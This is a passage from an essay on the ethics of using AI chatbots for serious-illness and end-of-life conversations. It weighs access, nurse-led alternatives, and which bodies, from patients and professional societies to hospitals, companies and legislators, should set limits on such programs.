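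Weizenbaum's argument is much less convincing when applied to asking questions. People have long filled in advance directives at home using printed forms, and nobody calls this an obscenity, although a form has no compassion. Asking a patient what a good day looks like doesn't require wisdom, but knowing what to do when she begins to cry, or recommending that she stop chemotherapy, does. His objection therefore applies to only part of a serious illness conversation.

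The claim that machines will *always* lack these qualities also has a problem. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself. If his objection rests on missing compassion, it would no longer apply to a machine that acquired some. The objection would then be contingent after all, though on something far more remote than a lower error rate. He also said that people alone should attempt certain acts of thought "however intelligent machines may be made to be". That version applies to all machines, but it needs a reason other than missing compassion.

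A critical review of the book, which Fujita (2023) reposted, points out that even if computers cannot match every human ability, whether they may sometimes take a person's place depends on what counts as dehumanising. The Fremont case suggests one answer, that having a machine handle the gravest moment of a patient's life dehumanises him if he did not choose it and people could have come. Asking him beforehand whether he would like to think through some questions on a tablet is quite different.

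Brendel does not go as far as Weizenbaum. Citing respect, she doubts that language models should judge whether patients have decision-making capacity or work out what they would have wanted. But when the interviewer asked whether people should always make such decisions, she replied that "always" was a really strong word, although she would be hard-pressed ever to give away "our humanity" in decisions of high consequence. Her answer leaves room for programs that inform people without deciding for them.

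### The patients whom a ban would leave with nobody

A ban on AI conversations would be a considerable loss to the many seriously ill people who never talk with a doctor about dying, or do so only a few weeks before death, though a patient whose doctor has an hour to talk would lose nothing. Some doctors hurry, avoid the word "dying" or leave before the patient has thought of her question, and a program with unlimited time could easily do better. Some patients would also rather talk to a machine, and a ban meant to respect patients would overrule that preference.

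A ban would mainly harm people who already have the least. Brendel points out that language models could help to care for populations with no doctor within a day's travel. In the survey about what a chatbot knows about life, one participant said that a medical professional would be ideal, and added, "There just isn't time though. I have Medicaid." Medicaid is the American public insurance for people on low incomes. If only a doctor may have the conversation, this person will probably never have it. Few defenders of a ban would say that it is better for nobody to ask what she wants than for a program to ask, but their position commits them to that view.

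Kamal, the president of the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine, offers a compromise in a column for the academy. He would like the "A" in AI to stand for "assistive". A chatbot could ask patients about their hopes and worries by text or voice and draft an advance care plan, which the clinical team would then discuss with them. He expects that people will always have to oversee the software. He compares it to his seven-year-old son, who also responds to guidance and can't be trusted with every question.

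The survey suggests patients would divide the work in much the same way. Between February and June 2025, researchers at the University at Buffalo questioned 203 American adults, 75 with a life-limiting illness and 128 who were healthy and at least 50 years old. Participants judged whether a chatbot could give accurate information for each of 11 kinds of help. They readily trusted it with practical jobs, such as finding somewhere to be treated or preparing questions for an appointment, but trusted it much less to diagnose symptoms or provide comfort. Ill and healthy people hardly differed, except that ill people were more willing to let a chatbot help them find the right specialist.

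For the planning conversation itself, 73.9% of respondents preferred to talk with a medical professional in person, 7.4% preferred a chatbot, and 23.6% were unsure or had no preference. (The figures add up to about 105%, presumably because some people chose more than one answer.) People felt most comfortable with a chatbot that immediately identified itself as one, and were more open to using one if their doctor would follow up in person. They preferred typing to talking and strongly disliked the idea of a chatbot that implied it was a person.

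These answers are a fair guide to what people would like, but they do not refute the access argument. The survey compared a chatbot with an in-person professional, while the patient on Medicaid may have to choose between a chatbot and nothing. Nearly half of the participants held a graduate degree, and all of them could complete an online survey, so the survey included few of the people a ban would hurt most. Participants also had to imagine using a chatbot. Most of the patients who tried ED GOAL-AI found it completely acceptable, though they had volunteered to try it.

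Kamal's compromise has the same gap. It works for a patient whose clinical team is short of time, because the team can pick up the draft. It does much less for someone with no doctor within a day's travel, whose plan may stay a draft. Kamal also has humans step in "when it's time for their highest and best use", but a patient may need one at the first question.

### A chatbot or a nurse

The access argument depends on the assumption that, without a program, patients would have no conversation at all. The trial by Ouchi and colleagues, at three emergency departments in Boston between 2022 and 2024, tested another alternative, a short conversation with a nurse. The nurses asked patients how ready they felt to talk about future care, went through a structured conversation about values, and prepared them to raise the subject with their own doctors. Afterwards the nurses noted what the patients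 had said in the medical record and, with permission, told the patients' doctors and booked follow-up appointments where they could.

After a month, the two groups scored almost the same on the main measure, readiness to talk to their doctor, with 3.37 out of 5 for the nurse group and 3.32 for usual care. Many patients had lowered their scores from 5 to 3, apparently because the conversation made them realise they had never really planned. That may be progress, but the researchers may also have come up with this explanation after seeing the results.

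Records kept by the patients' own clinicians tell a more encouraging story:

| Time after the start | Wishes recorded after a nurse's conversation (70 patients) | Wishes recorded after usual care (71 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 5 |
| 3 months | 17 | 7 |
| 6 months | 22 | 9 |

At six months the shares were 31.4% and 12.7%, so the nurses had to talk to five or six patients for each additional one whose clinician recorded their wishes (1 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3). The count leaves out the nurses' own notes, which an emergency doctor could also have used. This was a secondary measure, though, and several others showed no clear difference, including the number of patients who formally appointed someone to decide for them.

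Even with a nurse, 48 of the 70 patients had no new record from their own clinicians after six months. Making that record depends on a busy doctor, so a chatbot would run into the same problem. A program that holds many more conversations may simply produce many more unread summaries.

Other evidence favours dedicated nurses. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care* reports an analysis of a trial with 672 patients, in which 45.1% of those with nurse-led palliative care had an end-of-life conversation, compared with 14.8% of the others. By contrast, in *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions*, training existing emergency staff barely changed the rate. Giving the job to dedicated staff seems to work better than adding it to the work of people who already have another job.

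These conversations would not require many nurses. If a hospital had 1,500 suitable patients a year and each took an hour of a nurse's time, including notes and calls to doctors, the work would take 1,500 hours, which is less than one full-time post. The nurse would not have to work nights, because Ouchi and colleagues reached patients up to ten days after they went home. She could also work by video with patients who live a day's travel from the nearest doctor, provided they had an internet connection, which a chatbot would usually need too.

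The trial is a limited model for other hospitals. The researchers screened 3,227 people to enrol 141, all of them clinically stable English speakers from one health system. An experienced palliative care nurse reviewed every enrolment and coached the nurses throughout, which an ordinary hospital might not pay for. Hospitals need a trial that randomly assigns seriously ill patients to a nurse, a program, or a program followed by a nurse, but no one has done one yet.

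A program that meets the conditions for answerability would also save less staff time than it appears to. If a named nurse has to read each conversation the same day, correct the record, and visit or phone the patient, the software replaces only the opening questions. It may still be worth having, since patients could use it at their own pace and the nurse could start from their answers. But a hospital that used it to do without the nurse would no longer meet the conditions for answerability.

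For a patient tonight, the choice may be between a program and nothing, and a carefully limited program is better than nothing. But a hospital planning next year's budget could hire a nurse. If it declines to, and then defends the program by saying nobody else is available, it is citing a shortage it chose. If its private patients get a nurse while people on Medicaid get the program, the argument that a program is better than nothing has become an excuse for giving poor people less.

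A few patients would choose the program even if a nurse were free to talk. Suppose these programs have become as accurate as doctors, and a man asks his hospital to let one give him his scan results at home late one evening, so that nobody has to watch him take them in. Respect for him is a reason to agree, since the bad news is his. He would still need a nurse he knows to phone the next morning. The hospital would also have to ask him how he wants to get his results before anyone has looked at the scan, so that the question doesn't hint at what it shows.

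## Who should set the limits

A patient who wants an AI program to give him his scan results at home needs his hospital to agree, and the hospital may be following a rule written by a doctors' society, a software company or a legislature. All of them have some claim to decide what AI may do when people talk about dying. But they have different reasons for their claims, and a reason that justifies one limit may not justify another.

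### Expertise, being affected and having a mandate

An engineer can estimate how often an AI program invents facts, and a palliative care nurse can predict which questions will upset patients. Their expertise is a good reason to let them settle matters of fact, but it gives them no special authority over matters of value. Similarly, an oncologist may know that a drug shrinks tumours in four patients out of ten, but that does not tell her whether a patient should spend her last months taking it.

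People who have to live with a decision also deserve a say in it, whether or not they are experts. These are above all the patient, but also the husband who later reads her record and the nurse who has to answer the program's calls for help. Giving them all a say does not settle what to do when they disagree.

Legislators, and the regulators who act for them, have a mandate from voters. Unlike experts or patients, they have the authority to make rules that bind people who disagree. But voters rarely choose legislators for their views on palliative care, and many of the people most affected by a rule about dying will not live until the next election.

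Several groups have a part in deciding how quickly someone must come when a program reports that a patient is in distress. Nurses know how long staff usually take and what happens to patients who wait, and patients know when waiting starts to feel like being abandoned. Only a legislature or a regulator can make every hospital meet the standard, including those that would rather not pay for it.

### What a patient can decide alone

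Patients have the most authority when they refuse something. Those with capacity may decline to talk to a program, stop halfway through or choose not to hear a prognosis, and no expert may overrule them. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* proposes making part of this a standing right, so that anyone receiving palliative care could choose a pathway delivered only by people. Patients have less authority to demand things, and cannot oblige a surgeon to operate or a hospital to run a program that it has reason to think unsafe.

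A patient cannot set most of the limits herself, because by the time a nurse hands her the tablet, the designers have chosen the AI's questions and the hospital has decided who will answer its alerts. She may also be in pain, and she has no way to check how often the AI makes mistakes. Patients can waive limits or add their own, but someone else has to set sensible ones beforehand.

A waiver also covers only risks to the person who gives it. A woman may let a program discuss her own prognosis, but she cannot permit it to store what her sister told her in confidence about the family.

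### Clinicians and their societies

Professional societies claim authority mainly as experts. In its latest ethics paper, the American College of Physicians (ACP), an internal medicine society, also treats doctors' right to regulate themselves as a privilege that society has granted them, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). If so, part of the profession's authority comes from the public, which can narrow it.

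In June 2024 the College published its first position paper on AI, which Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024) discuss in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. The first of its ten recommendations is that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning. The College also wanted patients to know, when possible, that AI tools were probably being used in their care, and developers to be accountable for how their models perform. It thought it was too early to comment on the full implications of generative AI, the kind that can hold a conversation.

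In August 2026 the College followed this with a paper on ethics, whose first author is Matthew DeCamp, a leader of the research on UCHealth's chatbot. The announcement, American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026), lists "Rationality, Self-Governance, and Competence" as three guideposts. "Rationality" is evidently a slip for "relationality", the word that other summaries use. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the College chose relationality as a guidepost because AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance.

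Better software would not remove the point about accountability, but it might weaken the point about values. A program that had talked with a patient every week for two years might follow changes in her wishes more closely than a hospital doctor who had only recently met her.

The College addresses medicine in general. According to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, it counts about 200 ethics guidelines for AI and 17 consensus statements worldwide but finds little practical guidance for doctors' meetings with patients. The American Geriatrics Society's position statement, *Generative AI in the care of older adults* (Bharija, Khan, Pavon and co-authors, 2026), comes closer to the subject. It identifies discussions about goals of care, and consent from people whose capacity may be in doubt, as high-stakes tasks that training data may under-represent. It calls for a clinician to be involved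 whenever generative AI is in use, and for developers to test it on older people and measure outcomes that matter at that age.

The American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine (AAHPM), which represents the specialists who hold these conversations most often, has not taken a position on AI. AAHPM's *Where We Stand* lists its official statements, which cover subjects such as palliative sedation, assisted dying and feeding tubes, but not AI. Its summaries of its January and June 2026 board meetings do not mention AI either. Delegates at the American Medical Association's 2026 annual meeting voted to oppose autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. AAHPM has delegates there, but its own account of the meeting, *Amplifying Your Voice*, describes work on Medicaid,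 research grants and prescribing. The column in which Kamal, AAHPM's president, argued for "assistive" AI is a personal view.

Even if the Academy wanted to take a position on AI, it would be unlikely to publish one before 2027. The committee it set up for position statements in the summer of 2025 aims to write or revise one or two a year, and the first round of proposals closed on 16 June 2026. According to AAHPM's *Position Statement Requests*, drafting usually takes six to twelve months, after which members have ten working days to comment and the board votes.

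The Association of Professional Chaplains has already set up a task force to write ethical guidelines for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger et al., 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds and see how the group responded. Eighty-three people finished both rounds, including chaplains, managers, academics and specialists in theology and ethics. About 95% of those who gave an opinion agreed that AI can already help with administrative tasks, but only 42% agreed that it can help with engaging patients directly. The panel largely agreed on practical limits, such as human oversight and privacy protection, but was more divided about the theological and ethical objections behind them.

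A priest and a humanist may both insist that a person oversee the program without agreeing why, which is encouraging for anyone writing rules for people of many faiths and none. But the agreement could be fragile. When a case comes up that the rule doesn't cover, people usually go back to the reason for the rule, and the members of this panel would have different reasons.

Every profession also has an interest in keeping its own work, so "complement and not supplant" protects doctors' jobs as well as patients. Accepting limits on its own members is one sign of a society's good faith, and the College does this fairly well. It tells doctors to lean towards disclosing their use of AI, and treats the loss of clinical skill through over-reliance on software as an ethical risk that doctors must manage. It has done less well at consulting patients. For the 2024 paper it took advice from its governors,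 regents and subspecialty societies, and from its councils of students, trainees and early-career doctors. The 2026 paper recommends that patients help to oversee AI, but a College committee developed the paper and the College's board approved it.

### Hospitals and their ethics committees

A hospital is responsible for what happens on its wards, and it knows things that no national body can, such as whether any staff are free at three in the morning. These are good reasons to let it decide when and where a program may run. The College's 2026 paper favours this kind of local governance, in which hospitals would oversee an AI project from beginning to end, with stricter duties where the clinical risk is greater. Patients would help decide about fairness and oversight.

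The weakness of letting a hospital set its own limits is that the managers who decide whether a program is safe enough may also be counting on it to save nurses' time. Ethics committees are meant to be more independent, but they mostly wait for somebody to bring them a problem. Researchers have found no ethics consultations about AI on record, so a committee that relied on referrals would have had no AI cases to review.

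Research ethics boards are not setting these limits. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, by Thanarpan Peerawong and colleagues, examined 15 studies from 2021 to 2025. None reported a formal ethical review of the AI itself or a way of holding anyone accountable for it, though some teams may have done more than they described, since journal articles are short. The paper recommends committees that specialise in AI for palliative care, include patients and relatives, and work alongside a public register of the systems in use. A daughter who wondered whether software had prompted her mother's doctor could then look up which systems the hospital runs.

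A committee needs more than one such member. A single patient among eleven professionals will probably defer to them on anything that sounds technical, and a seriously ill member may have to stop after two meetings. Bereaved relatives could serve for years, and they know what happened after the conversation, which the patients can no longer describe. Small hospices cannot staff their own committee and would need to share one.

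### Whom designers have asked

In participatory design, the people who will use a system help decide what it should do, rather than only testing it once it exists. The argument for this is that people should have a say in systems that affect them. It also rests partly on patients' expertise, since nobody else knows as well what it is like to live with advanced cancer. None of the 15 studies that Peerawong and colleagues reviewed used participatory design. Only one was qualitative, and it drew on three members of a palliative care team. Peerawong and colleagues firmly criticise this, though they acknowledge that no patients or members of the public took part in their own review.

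Patient involvement would probably make the most difference in setting a tool's thresholds. Suppose a program calls a nurse at the faintest sign of distress, and of every ten night visits, three are needed and seven wake someone who was fine. An engineer can reduce the unnecessary visits, but only by missing some of the needed ones. Which error is worse depends on what patients would put up with, and they can judge that better than the engineer can.

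The studies that bear most directly on conversations about dying have consulted few seriously ill people:

| Study | People consulted | Seriously ill patients among them |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 55 older emergency patients, who tried a finished program | 20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 11 emergency doctors and nurses | 0 |
| Rhee and colleagues | 22 patients, care partners, clinicians and bioethicists | 6, all from one clinic |
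| Ahmad and colleagues | 3 doctors, 2 occupational therapists and 1 nurse | 0 |
| Winiger | 83 experts in spiritual care and related fields | None took part as patients |
| University at Buffalo survey | 203 adults, online | 75 |

Zhao, Rhee and Ahmad's teams interviewed 39 people in total about what AI should do. Six were patients (15%), four were care partners and 29 were professionals. The patients in the emergency department were the largest group to use a program, but Rahman and colleagues had already set its limits, so the patients could do little more than rate the result. The Buffalo survey reached more ill people than all the other studies combined, but its questions were only about imagined chatbots.

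The research includes almost no people in their last days. Many are too ill for an hour's interview, and researchers rightly hesitate to take up their time. Some could still answer one question at the bedside if a nurse they know asked it. Families are nearly as absent from the research, although they live longest with what a program has said or recorded. Peerawong and colleagues found no study set in long-term care homes, where many people die. Fourteen of the 15 studies they reviewed came from what they call the Global North, and the review covered only work in English.

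Including people whose languages and faiths were left out could change the limits. In some families, relatives expect to hear bad news first and decide how much to pass on, and some patients prefer this. Rahman and colleagues' program put its questions directly to the patient. A designer who consults only English speakers willing to use such a program is unlikely to learn that it should first ask whom to talk to.

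Consulting patients gives designers better information but doesn't authorize those patients to decide for others. A 48-year-old patient at a Boston clinic, for example, has no authority to set limits for an 88-year-old farmer. A patient group's recommendations should therefore be defaults that the next patient can change, unless the change would put someone else at risk.

### Companies and the chatbot at home

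The companies that make general chatbots probably control more conversations about dying than any hospital, because people can ask about their illness at home, at any hour, without a doctor. The companies also know how their models work and can change them. But control is not one of the three grounds. Their engineers are experts in software, not in caring for the dying, patients did not choose these companies to regulate medicine, and the companies benefit when people keep talking.

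OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. Such a rule is hard to apply to a woman at home who types "Will the chemotherapy work?" She wants tailored advice, and nobody is there to check whether a professional is involved. The rule also doesn't specify how the model should reply, so it could refuse, explain response rates in general terms or offer to help her prepare for her next appointment.

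Outsiders can't easily find out how often such conversations happen. According to Winiger and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic put the share of messages with a social or emotional purpose in the low single digits, while figures from advocacy and policy groups suggest that a third of people in Britain use chatbots for mental health support. Both could be true, because the companies count messages and the other groups count people. If someone sends 100 messages a month and two are about her cancer, those two are only 2% of her messages, but they may matter more to her than the rest. A company that wanted its limits to carry authority could publish what its models are supposed to do when someone asks how long they have to live, and let palliative clinicians and patients test whether the models do it.

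### Legislators, regulators and public bodies

California has passed two laws that apply to patient-facing AI. One of them, AB 3030, took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* gives the law's text. If a provider uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it. It must also tell patients how to reach a human, as the law firm BCLP explains in *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt.

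AB 489 took effect a year later. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), it extends an older ban on falsely implying that one holds a healthcare licence to companies that develop or deploy AI, covering both their advertising and how their products behave. Licensing boards can take them to court. The California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025) records that the bill came from the California Medical Association and a trade union, SEIU California, and passed the Assembly by 79 votes to none. Both organisations have members to protect, but elected politicians of both parties voted for the bill, which gives it an authority that neither organisation has alone.

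How these laws protect the woman with bowel cancer depends on where her answer comes from. If a hospital program answers her question about chemotherapy, the hospital must show her the disclaimer and tell her how to reach a person. If AI drafts the answer and her doctor reads it before sending it, AB 3030 does not require a disclaimer, although the College's 2026 guidance leans towards telling her that AI was used. If she asks a general chatbot at home, AB 3030 does not protect her, because the company that runs it is not a healthcare provider. AB 489 protects her there only if the chatbot passes itself off as a doctor.

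Neither law settles whether a program may tell a patient that she has six months to live, because both mainly concern who is speaking rather than what the speaker may say. AB 3030 may not cover a program that only asks patients about their values, since asking what a good day looks like conveys no clinical information.

The European Union has also concentrated on identity. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires companies from August 2026 to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Legislators are well suited to setting this kind of rule, because nearly everyone wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, and a company can comply without knowing anything about palliative care. A law on how to answer "Am I dying?" would be harder to write, because it would have to fit both a frightened 30-year-old and a 90-year-old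 who has been ready for years.

Unlike professional societies, regulators can punish companies. Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to delete products built by misusing customers' data. A hospice on its own would have little hope of making a company delete a model trained on its patients' recordings.

Other public bodies advise without binding anyone. In 2021 the World Health Organization published six principles for AI in health:

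1. Protect people's autonomy.
2. Promote well-being, safety and the public interest.
3. Make systems transparent and explainable.
4. Ensure responsibility and accountability.
5. Ensure inclusiveness and equity.
6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

Peerawong and colleagues compared their 15 studies with these principles and found gaps under every one. Specific consent to AI was rarely described, most of the systems lacked explanations that patients could follow, and nobody mentioned the environment. However, most of the studies were about predicting deterioration or monitoring symptoms, so the comparison provides little evidence about conversations between patients and programs. The principles are also general enough to support both sides of a dispute, as when a patient demands a prognosis on grounds of autonomy and a hospital withholds it on grounds of safety.

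The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise American policymakers, took up the subject more directly in two webinars scheduled for 5 and 8 October 2026. According to their *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), one aim was to examine what health systems take on when they offer AI tools directly to patients. The organisers planned to clarify open questions and identify where guardrails might be needed, but not to make formal recommendations. They said the series would draw on health system leaders, researchers, ethicists and palliative care clinicians. Patients and families were not on that list, and the five planners came from a foundation, a university and three health organisations.

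### A patient who wants the chatbot's prognosis

Suppose a 71-year-old retired engineer with pancreatic cancer is using his hospital's program to prepare for a clinic visit. His oncologist has twice avoided saying how long he may have. He knows the program can read his record, so he asks it for an estimate. It tells him that the hospital does not allow it to discuss prognosis. He complains that the information is about his own life, that he has worked with estimates for 40 years, and that nobody else will give him one.

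If the hospital already holds an estimate, perhaps from software that picks out patients for serious illness conversations, he has a strong claim to hear it. He has capacity, he has asked, and it concerns him more than anyone. The hospital may insist that a clinician tell him, so that someone can explain the figure and how far to trust it. If the hospital doubts the figure's accuracy, it should explain those doubts to him rather than conceal that the figure exists.

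The patient has a weaker claim to have the program calculate a prognosis. The hospital's experts may know that nobody has tested its estimates on people with his disease. They can also argue that once the program is able to give a prognosis, it may give one to the next person who picks up the tablet, who may not want to know. The patient can accept that risk only for himself.

A hospital has no authority over what a patient asks on his own phone. If he gives a general chatbot his scan report and it replies "four to six months", a doctor who won't discuss the answer because a machine produced it leaves him to deal with it alone. She would do better to ask to see the answer and tell him which parts she agrees with.

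The hospital can therefore keep its ban, provided that a person answers his question soon. The ban assumes that clinicians handle this question better than the program does, but he doesn't benefit from their expertise if his oncologist keeps avoiding it. A palliative care doctor could see him within a day or two. If no such doctor is available, and the program's estimates have been tested on patients like him, it would be better to show him an estimate with a nurse beside him than to give him nothing.

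If the patient and the hospital still disagree, the ward should not make the final decision. Many committees would be too slow. If a committee meets monthly, a complaint waits about two weeks on average, which is a fifth of the time left to a patient with ten weeks to live. Two or three committee members, one of them a bereaved relative and none of them from his clinic, could hear him by phone within 48 hours.

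If trials showed that the program estimated survival better than oncologists did, the hospital could no longer cite its expertise as a reason to refuse the patient. Its remaining reason would be the risk to other patients, which designers could deal with by putting prognosis in a separate program that opens only when a patient and a clinician both ask for it. If the hospital still refused, it would be imposing its own view of how he should learn that he is dying, even though he is the one who has to hear it.
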